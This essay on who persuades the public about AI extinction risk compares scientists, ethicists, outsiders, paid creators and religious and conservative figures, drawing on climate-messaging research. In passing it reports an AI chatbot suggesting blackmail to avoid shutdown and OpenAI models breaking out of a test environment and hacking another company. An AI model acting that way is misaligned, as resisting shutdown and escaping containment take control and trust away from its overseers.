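In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans. Half read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. The table shows how much the endorsement changed trust, in standard deviations, among the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump.

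| Statement | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | -0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | -0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | -0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | -0.16 | +0.02 |

These are very large effects on trust in *Nature*. The only gain among Biden supporters that chance could not easily explain was the 0.11.

Trump supporters also acted on their distrust. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement, 37% asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23% of those who had. The endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

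Trump supporters who had not expected the journal to take sides lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had taken sides. A scientist with no political reputation may therefore lose the most trust by endorsing a candidate. But Zhang measured trust immediately, so it may have recovered later, and people may react differently to a person than to a journal.

Politicians can also draw scientists into politics by quoting them. Senator Sanders cited both Hinton and Bengio at a panel on AI's "existential threat" in April 2026. Bender and Hanna (2026) complained about this in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast. Being quoted by a senator is much less partisan than endorsing one, but researchers could easily test whether it still makes Republicans trust a scientist less.

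### Is a prize for neural networks expertise about their effects?

Goudarzi (2023), reporting on the extinction statement for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, introduced Hinton as "a godfather of AI", a nickname that suggests he is an authority on everything to do with AI. Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's director of research, argues that Hinton and Bengio are speaking on a different subject from the AI research that earned them scientific credibility, and that people who study harm are the ones to ask about it.

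Hanna is partly right. An extinction warning combines three claims: that machines will become much smarter than people, that nobody will know how to control them, and that companies and governments will build them anyway. Hinton's prizes are good evidence that he understands what neural networks can learn, which is relevant to the first claim and, to some extent, the second. They aren't evidence of how well he judges companies and governments, which matters for the third.

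One of Hinton's own forecasts shows the difference. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists, whose work includes much more than reading scans. He has since said he spoke too broadly. Sociologists of technology would also be wary of his confidence now. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a prediction from that field that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed.

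But Hanna's objection would also disqualify most other experts. Nobody has studied the effects of superintelligence, because it doesn't exist yet, and research on biased hiring software doesn't show whether people could switch off a machine smarter than they are. Bengio can also answer the objection better than Hinton can, because he chairs the International AI Safety Report, for which about a hundred experts review evidence on many kinds of harm from AI. His authority therefore no longer depends only on his prize.

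### What LeCun's dissent tells an audience

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, but he thinks they are wrong about the risk of human extinction from AI. He has long argued that language models lack a basic understanding of the physical world, and that engineers will be able to build safe goals into the systems that replace them.

In the earlier example, two independent scientists raised a listener's belief in the danger from 20% to 80%. If they were Hinton and Bengio, and the listener trusted LeCun's judgement as much as theirs, his denial would cancel one of the warnings and lower the belief to 50%.

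The listener might give LeCun's view less weight because he runs an AI company. If they think he would be 70% likely to deny the danger if it were real and 95% likely if it weren't, his denial lowers their confidence that the danger is real only from 80% to 75%.

His dissent also makes the prize itself less impressive. Suppose the listener first gives even odds to two possibilities: that winners of the Turing Award judge AI's dangers correctly 95% of the time, or that they do no better than tossing a coin. If they are that reliable and judge separately, the chance that three of them will disagree is

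1 − 0.95³ − 0.05³ = 14%

If the three prize winners are guessing, the chance that they disagree is 75%. Once the listener learns that they do disagree, the probability that the winners are reliable falls from 50% to 16%. Hinton's prize should then do little to persuade this listener, so Hinton has to rely on his arguments.

Few people reason so carefully, and many will never have heard of LeCun. But a campaign that introduces Hinton as a Turing Award winner invites opponents to cite LeCun, who won the same award. The campaign might do better to explain what the two men disagree about, since listeners can judge some of that themselves by watching what AI systems learn to do.

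### Ethicists and present harms

AI ethicists can point to harms that have already happened. In *Taking on the AI Con*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender about their book, *The AI Con*. Hanna said that AI won't take people's jobs but will make those jobs worse. Some employees now have to supervise unreliable chatbots, and some companies lay people off and rehire them as gig workers. Bender added that there are always people doing hidden work behind systems that companies market as fully automated.

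They also described damage to public services and science. Hanna said that Los Angeles officials' plan to speed up building permits with an AI tool after the city's fires would bypass the careful work of urban planners. Bender said researchers under pressure to publish can use chatbots to produce papers faster than their colleagues can check them.

A listener can check such claims without trusting a forecast. Some ethicists have also lost jobs over their views, which has happened to few people who warn about extinction. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over the Stochastic Parrots paper, although Google said she had resigned. The company fired her co-author Margaret Mitchell two months later.

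The ethicists often dismiss extinction warnings with more confidence than the evidence allows, which weakens them as messengers. Nathalie Maréchal, a guest on Bender and Hanna's podcast, spoke of an "overwhelming scientific consensus" that the idea is "cuckoo". Surveys of AI researchers show no such consensus. Bender calls chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines", a description that is hard to accept for anyone who knows that AI systems have made original contributions to theoretical physics. Listeners who notice such overstatements may doubt what the ethicists say about hiring or surveillance, where their evidence is much better.

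### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Since the pause letter of March 2023, ethicists have criticized extinction warnings for drawing attention away from present harms. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes a reply in which Gebru, Bender and their co-authors agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals by steering the discussion towards imaginary digital minds.

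A *Nature* editorial took the same view that June. *Big bang, low bar* quotes it as calling such narratives "not constructive". Popular Science quotes Dan Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, as saying that it would be reckless to consider only present harms or to ignore them.

On Bender and Hanna's podcast, Maréchal argued that warnings about rogue AI let the people who build and sell it escape responsibility. She observed that nobody discusses nuclear weapons as if the bombs make decisions. But a bomb doesn't choose its target, whereas OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. OpenAI is still responsible for that, and people can also worry about what its models might do next.

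*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of whether people who read about extinction stop worrying about present harms. It reports three preregistered experiments, run between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. The first and third used only Americans, and half the participants in the second were British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they all sounded alike.

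In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing extinction, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
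| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | -0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the ethicists, and it narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.051). It also disappeared in the third experiment. Judging from that experiment's p-value, the true effect was probably between about -0.2 and +0.4, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely. The only clearly significant change in the table is the rise of 0.18, which suggests reading about extinction can make people slightly more worried about AI in general.

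This is strong evidence against one version of the charge, that hearing about extinction makes individuals care less about bias or misinformation. But survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, while editors and senators have to choose which ones get a front page or a hearing. Hoes and Gilardi did not test those choices. They also measured the effect of a few headlines, which may differ from that of years of coverage.

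Bender and Hanna's examples of distracted politicians are weak. They say that Sanders has moved from workers' rights to AI doom, but he had recently held a press conference with union leaders, and Maréchal, who attended, was impressed by how well they explained the threat to labour. Bender also cites the Senate's AI Insight Forums, but only one of the nine was devoted to fears of doom.

Since all the headlines looked like newspaper reports, the experiments also can't show whether an ethicist persuades better than a scientist. But in the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. An ethicist who warns about present harms will therefore meet less resistance than someone who warns of extinction, but will also find fewer people who still need persuading.

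### Outsiders and the Harvard talk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have no AI company to promote or academic post to protect, but they also lack the credentials that make people listen to a stranger. Yudkowsky never went to university, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares runs, is little known to the public. By contrast, listeners assume that a company engineer understands AI but wonder what her employer wants.

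Their independence is also limited, because Soares leads an organisation whose purpose is to warn about AI and both men have a book to sell. They would lose something if the danger turned out to be small. But they were warning about superintelligence long before doing so brought anyone fame.

People who don't know a speaker have to judge the arguments, which takes time. An outsider should therefore do better with an audience willing to listen for an hour than in a headline. Soares had such an audience at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed it for 35 minutes with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions.

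*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

That makes the talk sound more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40% to 60%, and the median moved up by one. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

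| How much they already knew about the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their minds most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them or because they were less able to spot the weak points. The 20% of experts who moved down were only two people.

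The audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the share who moved up would be 22%, not 33%.

It is also hard to say how far Soares succeeded as an outsider, because Harvard's science division co-hosted the event and a Harvard physicist shared the stage. Their involvement lent him some of the credentials he lacked, and the talk might have gone differently without it.

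### Paying creators to carry the warning

Campaign groups can also reach the public through online creators who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how they pay these creators to make videos about AI. The videos that ControlAI, a British campaign group, had posted on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total. One video that it paid another creator to make received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science series SciShow that it sponsored received 1.8 million.

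The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output to be about AI's effects on society. One of the creators, Janet Oganah, has a mostly female audience with many viewers from the African diaspora. She says her viewers might not otherwise hear from people worried about AI safety.

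View counts show how widely a video was seen, but not whether it persuaded anyone. Viewers also have reason to doubt a paid creator, who might have made the same video even if AI were safe. They should treat the video like a warning from anyone else who profits from alarm.

Labelling a commercial post as an advertisement tends to make people more sceptical of it. Viewers might be more forgiving of a warning about AI, which isn't advertising a product, but no one seems to have tested this. Hiding the payment would be worse. Viewers who found out later would have reason to doubt the creator's honesty as well as the video, and opponents who already accuse the campaigners of manufacturing fear could cite it as a strong example.

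Sponsors also can't assume that a creator agrees with them. Hank Green, SciShow's best-known host, wrote in a statement published by The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". This is good evidence that ControlAI's money didn't buy his opinion, but it is unlikely to make the warning more persuasive.

Some creators may also exaggerate to win viewers. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Viewers who later read the paper may trust the next warning less.

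### Why some people reject the extinction statement

In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the extinction statement, and why. It then sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
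| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

No category was about the people who signed the statement. Among the answers Rethink Priorities quotes, the closest to a complaint about them is that "these people" watch too many science fiction films.

This is weak evidence that the messenger doesn't matter. The question was about the statement, so people had little reason to mention who signed it. David Moss, who wrote up the results, also warns that people may not know the real causes of their opinions. Someone who distrusts Sam Altman might find the statement implausible without realising why.

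One reader suggested that people judge AI risk by whether people like them are worried, and that too many messengers are "nerdy white men". Moss replied that an experiment could easily test this, but that the existing evidence suggested otherwise. In the group's surveys, women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support a pause. The current messengers have evidently not kept women from worrying, though women might worry more if they heard more warnings from other women.

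The most common objection, that other problems matter more, suggests a different kind of messenger. Younger people raised it more often than older people (43% against 28%), and many of the people who raised it named climate change. Those who did may suspect that Hinton doesn't care enough about the climate when he warns them about AI. They could hardly suspect that of Bill McKibben, who has campaigned on climate change for decades and also signed the statement.

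## Can conservative and religious figures reach people whom scientists do not?

An environmentalist may listen to McKibben on AI because he is an environmentalist too. Researchers use the term *in-group messenger* for someone who shares the audience's party, faith or other valued identity. They have studied such messengers mostly on climate change, where many people don't believe scientists. In a March 2018 Gallup poll, 89% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans agreed that people were causing global warming.

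Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina, used to doubt climate change. In The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, he recalls knowing only that Al Gore wanted action, "and that was the end of the inquiry for me". Trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef helped change his mind. He then called for action himself, and in 2010 he lost his party's primary.

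### Republicans who contradict other Republicans

Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, tested whether politicians like Inglis can persuade people. Their main sample was 1,338 Americans from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read an article in which a Republican politician called the science unsettled and demands for regulation alarmist. All but one group also read a correction about the scientific consensus, which came from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

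The scientists' correction made people moderately more likely to accept that scientists agree. But Republicans and independents responded most to the Republican politician, according to the researchers' own account, *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018). The politician's advantage over a scientist was largest, at up to 15%, when they rated how serious climate change is. The usual advantage was probably smaller, since that figure is the largest of several differences.

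Democrats also agreed more with a Republican's correction than with a Democrat's, so shared identity can't fully explain the effect. Some of it probably came from surprise, as with the Republican senator who denied the "death panels" rumour.

*The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) reports less encouraging results from an experiment on COVID-19, vaccines and climate change. Corrections that cited a scientific consensus never worked better than ordinary corrections, and, as the title indicates, partisan messengers did not add much either.

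*The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) reports an experiment in which, in July 2018, 1,850 people recruited through Mechanical Turk read an appeal to cut emissions. The appeal stressed either environmental damage or the threat to national security, and it was attributed to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military leaders, climate scientists or no one. Because some people saw no messenger, the experiment can show whether naming one makes the appeal more or less effective.

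When Republican leaders made the environmental appeal, Republicans became more convinced of the threat and of the scientific consensus. When those leaders made the security appeal, Republicans became less likely to think that politics drives climate research, by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. Democratic leaders' environmental appeal made Republicans more likely to call climate change a hoax than the same appeal did with no name on it. Democrats hardly responded to any of the messengers, because most Democrats were already near the top of the scale.

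Surprisingly, naming climate scientists as the source did not measurably help the environmental appeal, and it harmed the security one. People who read the security appeal from scientists were less sure that the climate was changing and less supportive of laws promoting renewable energy than people who read it with no source named. Perhaps readers thought scientists had no business talking about war. Military leaders convinced people that climate change threatens national security, but their security appeal did not raise support for those laws.

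These results need caution because each of the ten groups had only about 185 people. The experiment could reliably detect differences of at least 0.29 standard deviations in the full sample, and only larger ones among Republicans. Bolsen and colleagues also made 56 comparisons (four messengers, two appeals and seven questions), about three of which would look significant by chance, and then repeated them within each party. Benegal and Scruggs also found an advantage for Republican messengers, so that result is more believable than the harm done by scientists' names, which could easily be a fluke.

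### Advertisements in two districts

Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested conservative and religious speakers outside the laboratory, in work they published in 2021. They chose two competitive congressional districts, one near St Louis and the other near Atlanta, and randomly selected zip codes to receive online video advertisements for a month in the summer of 2019. The Journalist's Resource lists the speakers:

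- Inglis
- Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general, who talked about military bases threatened by rising seas
- Jerry Taylor, the Republican president of a centrist think tank
- Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical Christian and climate scientist

The campaign delivered about seven videos per person. Goldberg's team then surveyed 1,600 people, half of them in areas that had received the advertisements.

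| Belief | Republicans, no ads | Republicans, ads | Democrats, no ads | Democrats, ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% |
| People are causing it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% |

Republicans in the advertising areas were also more likely to expect harm to future generations, by 41% to 25%, as The Journalist's Resource reports.

The survey included 540 Republicans, about 270 in each group. At that size, the margin of error on the first comparison is about 8 points either way, so chance alone could explain the 7-point gap. Chance is less likely to explain the 10-point gap. Nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

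The experiment compared advertisements with no advertisements, so it can't show that the speakers caused the gains. A professor with no religious or conservative ties might have done as well with the same facts. The gains among Democrats, of 6 and 9 points, were almost as large as those among Republicans, which suggests that the facts accounted for some of the effect. *Counteracting climate denial*, a review of the research, describes evangelical students who became more certain of climate change after a lecture by an evangelical climate scientist, but the content of the lecture may have persuaded them, rather than the speaker's faith.

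### What Pope Francis changed

In June 2015, Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, the first encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching) devoted to the environment. He seemed well placed to reach sceptics, since he led a socially conservative church with many Republican members. Before the encyclical, 62% of Catholic Democrats but 24% of Catholic Republicans believed that people were changing the climate.

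Nan Li and colleagues interviewed 1,381 Americans by telephone the week before the release of the Pope's encyclical on climate change and 1,374 others two weeks after it. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*, people who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned overall than those who had not. Liberals who knew of it worried more than other liberals, while conservatives who knew of it worried less than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics, whose political allies disagreed with the Pope, also rated him as less credible on climate change. Li's team concluded that they had lowered their opinion of the Pope's credibility instead of changing their views on climate change.

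That conclusion may be too strong, because the researchers could not randomise who heard about the encyclical. Conservatives who follow politics closely are more likely to hear about it, and they may have been more sceptical to begin with.

Asheley Landrum and colleagues reduced this problem by interviewing the same 602 people before and after the release, as reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's encyclical boosted his credibility on climate change, especially among liberals* (2017). They found no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was. Those who knew about the encyclical did find Francis more credible on the subject, but the increase was largest among liberals.

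A different survey had more favorable results for the Vatican. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, compared the same people's answers in March and October 2015. Support for climate action grew more among Catholics who went to church every week than among everyone else. Weekly churchgoers who had doubted global warming also became surer of it, although that result could be chance (p = 0.079). By October, Catholics had had months to hear about the encyclical at Mass, whereas Li's second round of interviews began only two weeks after its release.

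Francis argued that the science was solid and that Catholics had a religious duty to act. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy found that support for action rose mainly among people who became surer of the facts, not among those who came to see warming as a religious issue. If becoming surer of the facts caused the rise in support, Francis persuaded churchgoers with much the same information a scientist would have given, but they were more willing to accept it from him.

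Several experiments tested Francis's influence more directly:

- Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University and colleagues surveyed 1,212 American adults in May 2016 and showed half of them a photograph of Francis first, as Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict* describes. The photograph made people more likely to call climate change a moral issue, especially Republicans. It made Democrats, but not Republicans, feel more personally responsible.
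- Myrick and Comfort (2019), in *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change*, gave 415 people news stories with or without the Pope. Political independents had more negative attitudes when he appeared. Catholic Democrats became more supportive of climate policy, but Catholic independents became less so.
- Buckley (2020), in *Religious Elite Cues, Internal Division, and the Impact of Pope Francis*, gave Catholic voters either Francis's message or a similar one from unnamed environmental leaders. Conservative and very religious Catholics responded much as other Catholics did. The response depended far more on what people already thought of Francis.

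Buckley's experiment comes closest to measuring a messenger effect, and it suggests that liking the Pope matters more than being Catholic. Landrum's (2022) later review of all this research found signs of small and possibly temporary increases in Americans' climate concern, with conservatives responding less than liberals.

### Pope Leo's encyclical

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV calls for the world to disarm AI much as it has tried to disarm nuclear weapons. He also warns of automated warfare, "digital slavery" and prejudiced algorithms in health care, employment and security, according to Beecher Local's *Pope's AI warnings match Americans' responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026). He writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". Opponents of superintelligence say something similar, but Leo's main concern is human dignity, not survival.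 He also welcomes technology that relieves suffering, and the theologian Thomas Massaro, in *A.I. and the human person* (2026), describes Leo's judgements as measured.

Politicians and writers have paid attention to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*. In *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026), Catholic policy experts said it was shaping conversations in Congress and could help bring about protections for children online and for workers. Catholics have debated whether employees could cite it to claim a religious exemption from using AI at work (*Anna Rowlands on the 'Magnifica Humanitas' debates*, America Magazine, 2026). People outside the Church have also praised it. *Why I'm vibing with the pope's first big statement* (Fox, 2026) appeared in the Jewish newspaper *The Forward*, and *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman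 latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026) reports that Gates endorsed it three months after its release.

None of this shows whether Pope Leo has changed ordinary people's minds. He is popular, but people who like him may not take his advice about technology. In a poll reported by Scanlon (2026), in *Poll*, his net favourability (the share who like him minus the share who don't) was +37, compared with −17 for President Trump. An NBC News poll gave Leo +34 and artificial intelligence −20, according to a column in the conservative outlet The Blaze.

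That popularity is more promising because Buckley found that Catholics' response to Francis depended on their opinion of him. Researchers could run a similar experiment by attributing the same passage of *Magnifica Humanitas* to Leo for some readers and to an unnamed ethicist for others.

Leo, like Francis, could also lose standing with some conservative Catholics. His encyclical never mentions Trump, but many of its recommendations conflict with the administration's support for the technology industry, as the Institute for Family Studies' *How Pope Leo's Call to Disarm AI Clashes With Trump's Tech-First Agenda* (2026) points out. If the disagreement becomes a public quarrel, these Catholics may again side with their party over the Pope.

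### Work, children and human worth

Conservatives who criticise AI often talk about power and work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said in September 2025 that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and is installing a rich and powerful elite. The column in The Blaze raises questions about who designs AI systems, whose values they contain and who answers for their failures. It traces the right's suspicion of technology companies partly to years of fights over censorship on social media, and calls for AI companies to commit to free speech and individual liberty.

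The same column repeats estimates by Musk, Amodei and Hinton of the risk of catastrophe. Readers who would never attend a lecture by Hinton can learn his views from a conservative columnist, who does not need to be an expert to pass them on.

Steve Bannon and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore went further than Hawley did in that speech by signing the petition to ban superintelligence. Other religious leaders have mostly focused on more immediate dangers. In 2019 the Southern Baptists' public policy arm published an evangelical statement of principles on AI, with articles on work, privacy, sexuality and war. The statement also included a claim that no future advance in AI would usurp God, which is almost the opposite of an extinction warning. In January 2023, Jewish and Muslim leaders joined Catholic ones at the Vatican to sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, whose principles include transparency,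 impartiality, security and respect for privacy.

A campaign that recruits a pastor to warn of extinction may therefore be asking him to deliver somebody else's message. His congregation probably regards him as an authority on families and on what makes life worthwhile, but not on whether engineers can control a superintelligence. If people dislike hearing climate scientists talk about national security, they may react just as badly to a pastor who talks about neural networks. He would be more credible warning about chatbots that pose as children's friends.

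### Leo's words without Leo's name

In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that studies marriage and family life, published a survey comparing the appeal of several public figures' statements on AI. The survey covered almost 6,200 Americans, with a national sample and extra samples from Michigan and five Republican states. Leo's statement came from a message he wrote in November 2025, six months before the encyclical.

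| Author | Gist of the statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI harms working people and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, a technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

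Almost as many people disagreed with Andreessen (31%) as agreed with him.

The institute had removed the names from the statements, so Leo's lead came entirely from what he said and does not show that Americans trust the Pope more than Silicon Valley. Few people object to moral discernment, while Hawley's statement accuses an industry of undermining America. Adding the names would not have isolated Leo's influence, because the statements would still have differed. Altman's statement praised AI, so the survey also did not test how people respond to his warnings.

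The institute did run one randomised experiment, which asked voters how they would respond if a Republican or Democratic candidate in their district took a particular position on AI. Trump voters strongly favoured Republican candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. This suggests that a Republican who criticises AI companies can gain votes, whereas Inglis lost his seat after calling for climate action. However, people are poor judges of what would change their vote, and the institute campaigns for state regulation of AI.

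This should make Republican messengers easier to recruit for AI than for climate change, but it may also make them less persuasive. Benegal and Scruggs suspect that people listened to a Republican on climate partly because speaking out could end his career. A senator whose voters already dislike AI companies risks less by speaking out, so his warning is weaker evidence that he believes it.

### When the group is already worried

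In-group messengers are most useful when many members of the group are unconvinced. Suppose such a messenger could persuade a tenth of the people who don't yet share the concern. In 2018, about 650 of every 1,000 Republicans did not accept that people were warming the planet, so the messenger would persuade about 65. In the institute's survey, 71% of voters already called AI "concerning" or "a big threat". That leaves 290 of every 1,000, of whom the messenger would persuade 29. The two questions are different and the second covers voters of all parties, but there are clearly fewer people left to persuade about AI.

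Scientists' difficulty persuading some audiences also matters less for AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found that Americans who give science the least authority are at least as likely as others to see AI as very risky. On climate change, they are often the people campaigners most need to persuade.

People can worry about AI in general without worrying about extinction, however, and in either case they may not know which law to support. A conservative who fears for his children's jobs might hear from Hawley that companies should be liable for the harm they do, or from Bannon that nobody should build superintelligence. In-group messengers may do more good by explaining such proposals than by repeating the warning. The climate evidence gives only modest reason to hope that people would accept the proposals, since Republican leaders' effect on support for renewable energy laws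 was weak (p = 0.09 among Republicans).

Some conservatives still need persuading that AI is dangerous, including many of the 35% of voters who agreed with Sacks about cutting red tape. If they see AI mainly as a race against other countries, a retired general may be the best person to tell them that a weapon is useless to an army that can't control it. He would be speaking about his own field to people who tend to respect soldiers.

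Campaigners should be more careful about adding politicians' names to a warning that most people already accept. A Democratic leader's name might make Republicans suspicious of an AI warning they would have believed with no name attached, as it did with the climate appeal.

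## Will warnings about AI divide the public by party, as climate warnings did?

A Democratic leader's name made one climate appeal less believable to Republicans, and a similar effect may have divided the whole country over several decades. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found in Gallup polls that 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in 2001 said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010 the figures were 70% and 29%, widening the gap from 11 points to 41. The two parties' views on AI were still close in 2025.

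### How climate opinion split

An *elite cue* is a prominent political figure's position that followers use as a shortcut to their own opinion. Most people can't check a climate model but know which party they prefer, so they can follow its cues. The parties' cues on climate were fairly close at first. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

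The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula measured how often American news stories about climate change carried messages from each party's politicians, and compared the results with polls over time (*Party Cues in the News*, 2021). Republican scepticism rose after messages from Democratic politicians. This suggests that many Republicans were reacting against Democratic leaders rather than simply following their own.

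That reaction may be reasonable. A Republican who hears Al Gore call for action may not know whether the planet is warming, but he can guess that the remedy will involve taxes and regulation. In a 2014 study by the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, 22% of Republicans accepted a scientific statement about rising temperatures when the proposed remedy was regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market.

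A famous messenger can divide the public without changing its average opinion. Suppose the parties are the same size and 60% of each is worried about some danger. A Democratic senator gives a widely quoted speech, which raises the figure to 70% among Democrats and lowers it to 50% among Republicans. The national figure is still 60%, so the campaign that invited the senator may think the speech did nothing. But the parties are now 20 points apart, and Republican politicians have a new reason to oppose the senator's bill to address the danger.

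Merkley and Stecula's evidence from the news relies on timing, so it is weaker than a randomised comparison. For example, a climate bill in Congress could prompt Democrats to give interviews and also make Republicans suspicious, even if no Republican saw the interviews.

Many sociologists blame organised opposition by industry and conservative groups instead. Justin Farrell analysed 40,785 texts from 164 organisations that had opposed the scientific consensus or climate action between 1993 and 2013. Organisations with corporate funding were more likely to have produced polarising material. Peter Jacques and colleagues looked at 141 books that played down environmental problems and linked more than 92% of them to conservative think tanks. On this account, companies and free-market groups spread doubt about climate science, and Republican politicians and commentators repeated it.

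Merkley and Stecula compared the two accounts in an earlier paper, *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018). They found that organised sceptics appeared in relatively little of the mainstream coverage, while party politicians appeared often. This is a good objection to the idea that sceptics persuaded the public through the news, but a weaker one to the idea that they persuaded politicians, since a lobbyist can brief a senator or fund a primary challenger without appearing in a newspaper.

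If party cues caused the partisan split over climate warnings, Republicans should turn against AI warnings once they associate them with Democrats or once their own leaders reject them. If organised opposition caused it, the danger is that the AI industry will unite against regulation and work mainly through one party, which could divide the public no matter who gives the warnings.

### Before the parties took sides

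In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how state legislators responded to AI, an issue on which politicians were unusually free to choose their positions. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. They also followed four legislative debates over AI regulation that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022. The survey and the debates both showed broad support for regulation from the two parties, even for kinds that might have divided them.

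The political scientists name four things that can set off a party fight: competing definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tool, the people who take part, and the policy field a bill falls under. Supporters of AI laws often avoided a fight by choosing a field with little party conflict, which the political scientists call "subsystem shopping". For example, a rule against biased software is probably less divisive in insurance law than in a debate about policing.

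Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for cooperation later shrank because politicians tied AI to subjects already associated with one party, lobbyists coordinated better, and vague early agreement gave way to disputes over stronger rules. This explanation combines elements of both accounts of the climate split. The evidence may slightly overstate the early harmony between the parties, because only about 2% of legislators answered the survey and the case studies covered only bills that had passed.

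Republicans were at first more worried about AI than Democrats. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 saw AI as a risk to civilisation, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters, according to Business Insider. In a June 2025 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. The Republican figure had fallen by nine points since 2023, while the Democratic figure had risen.

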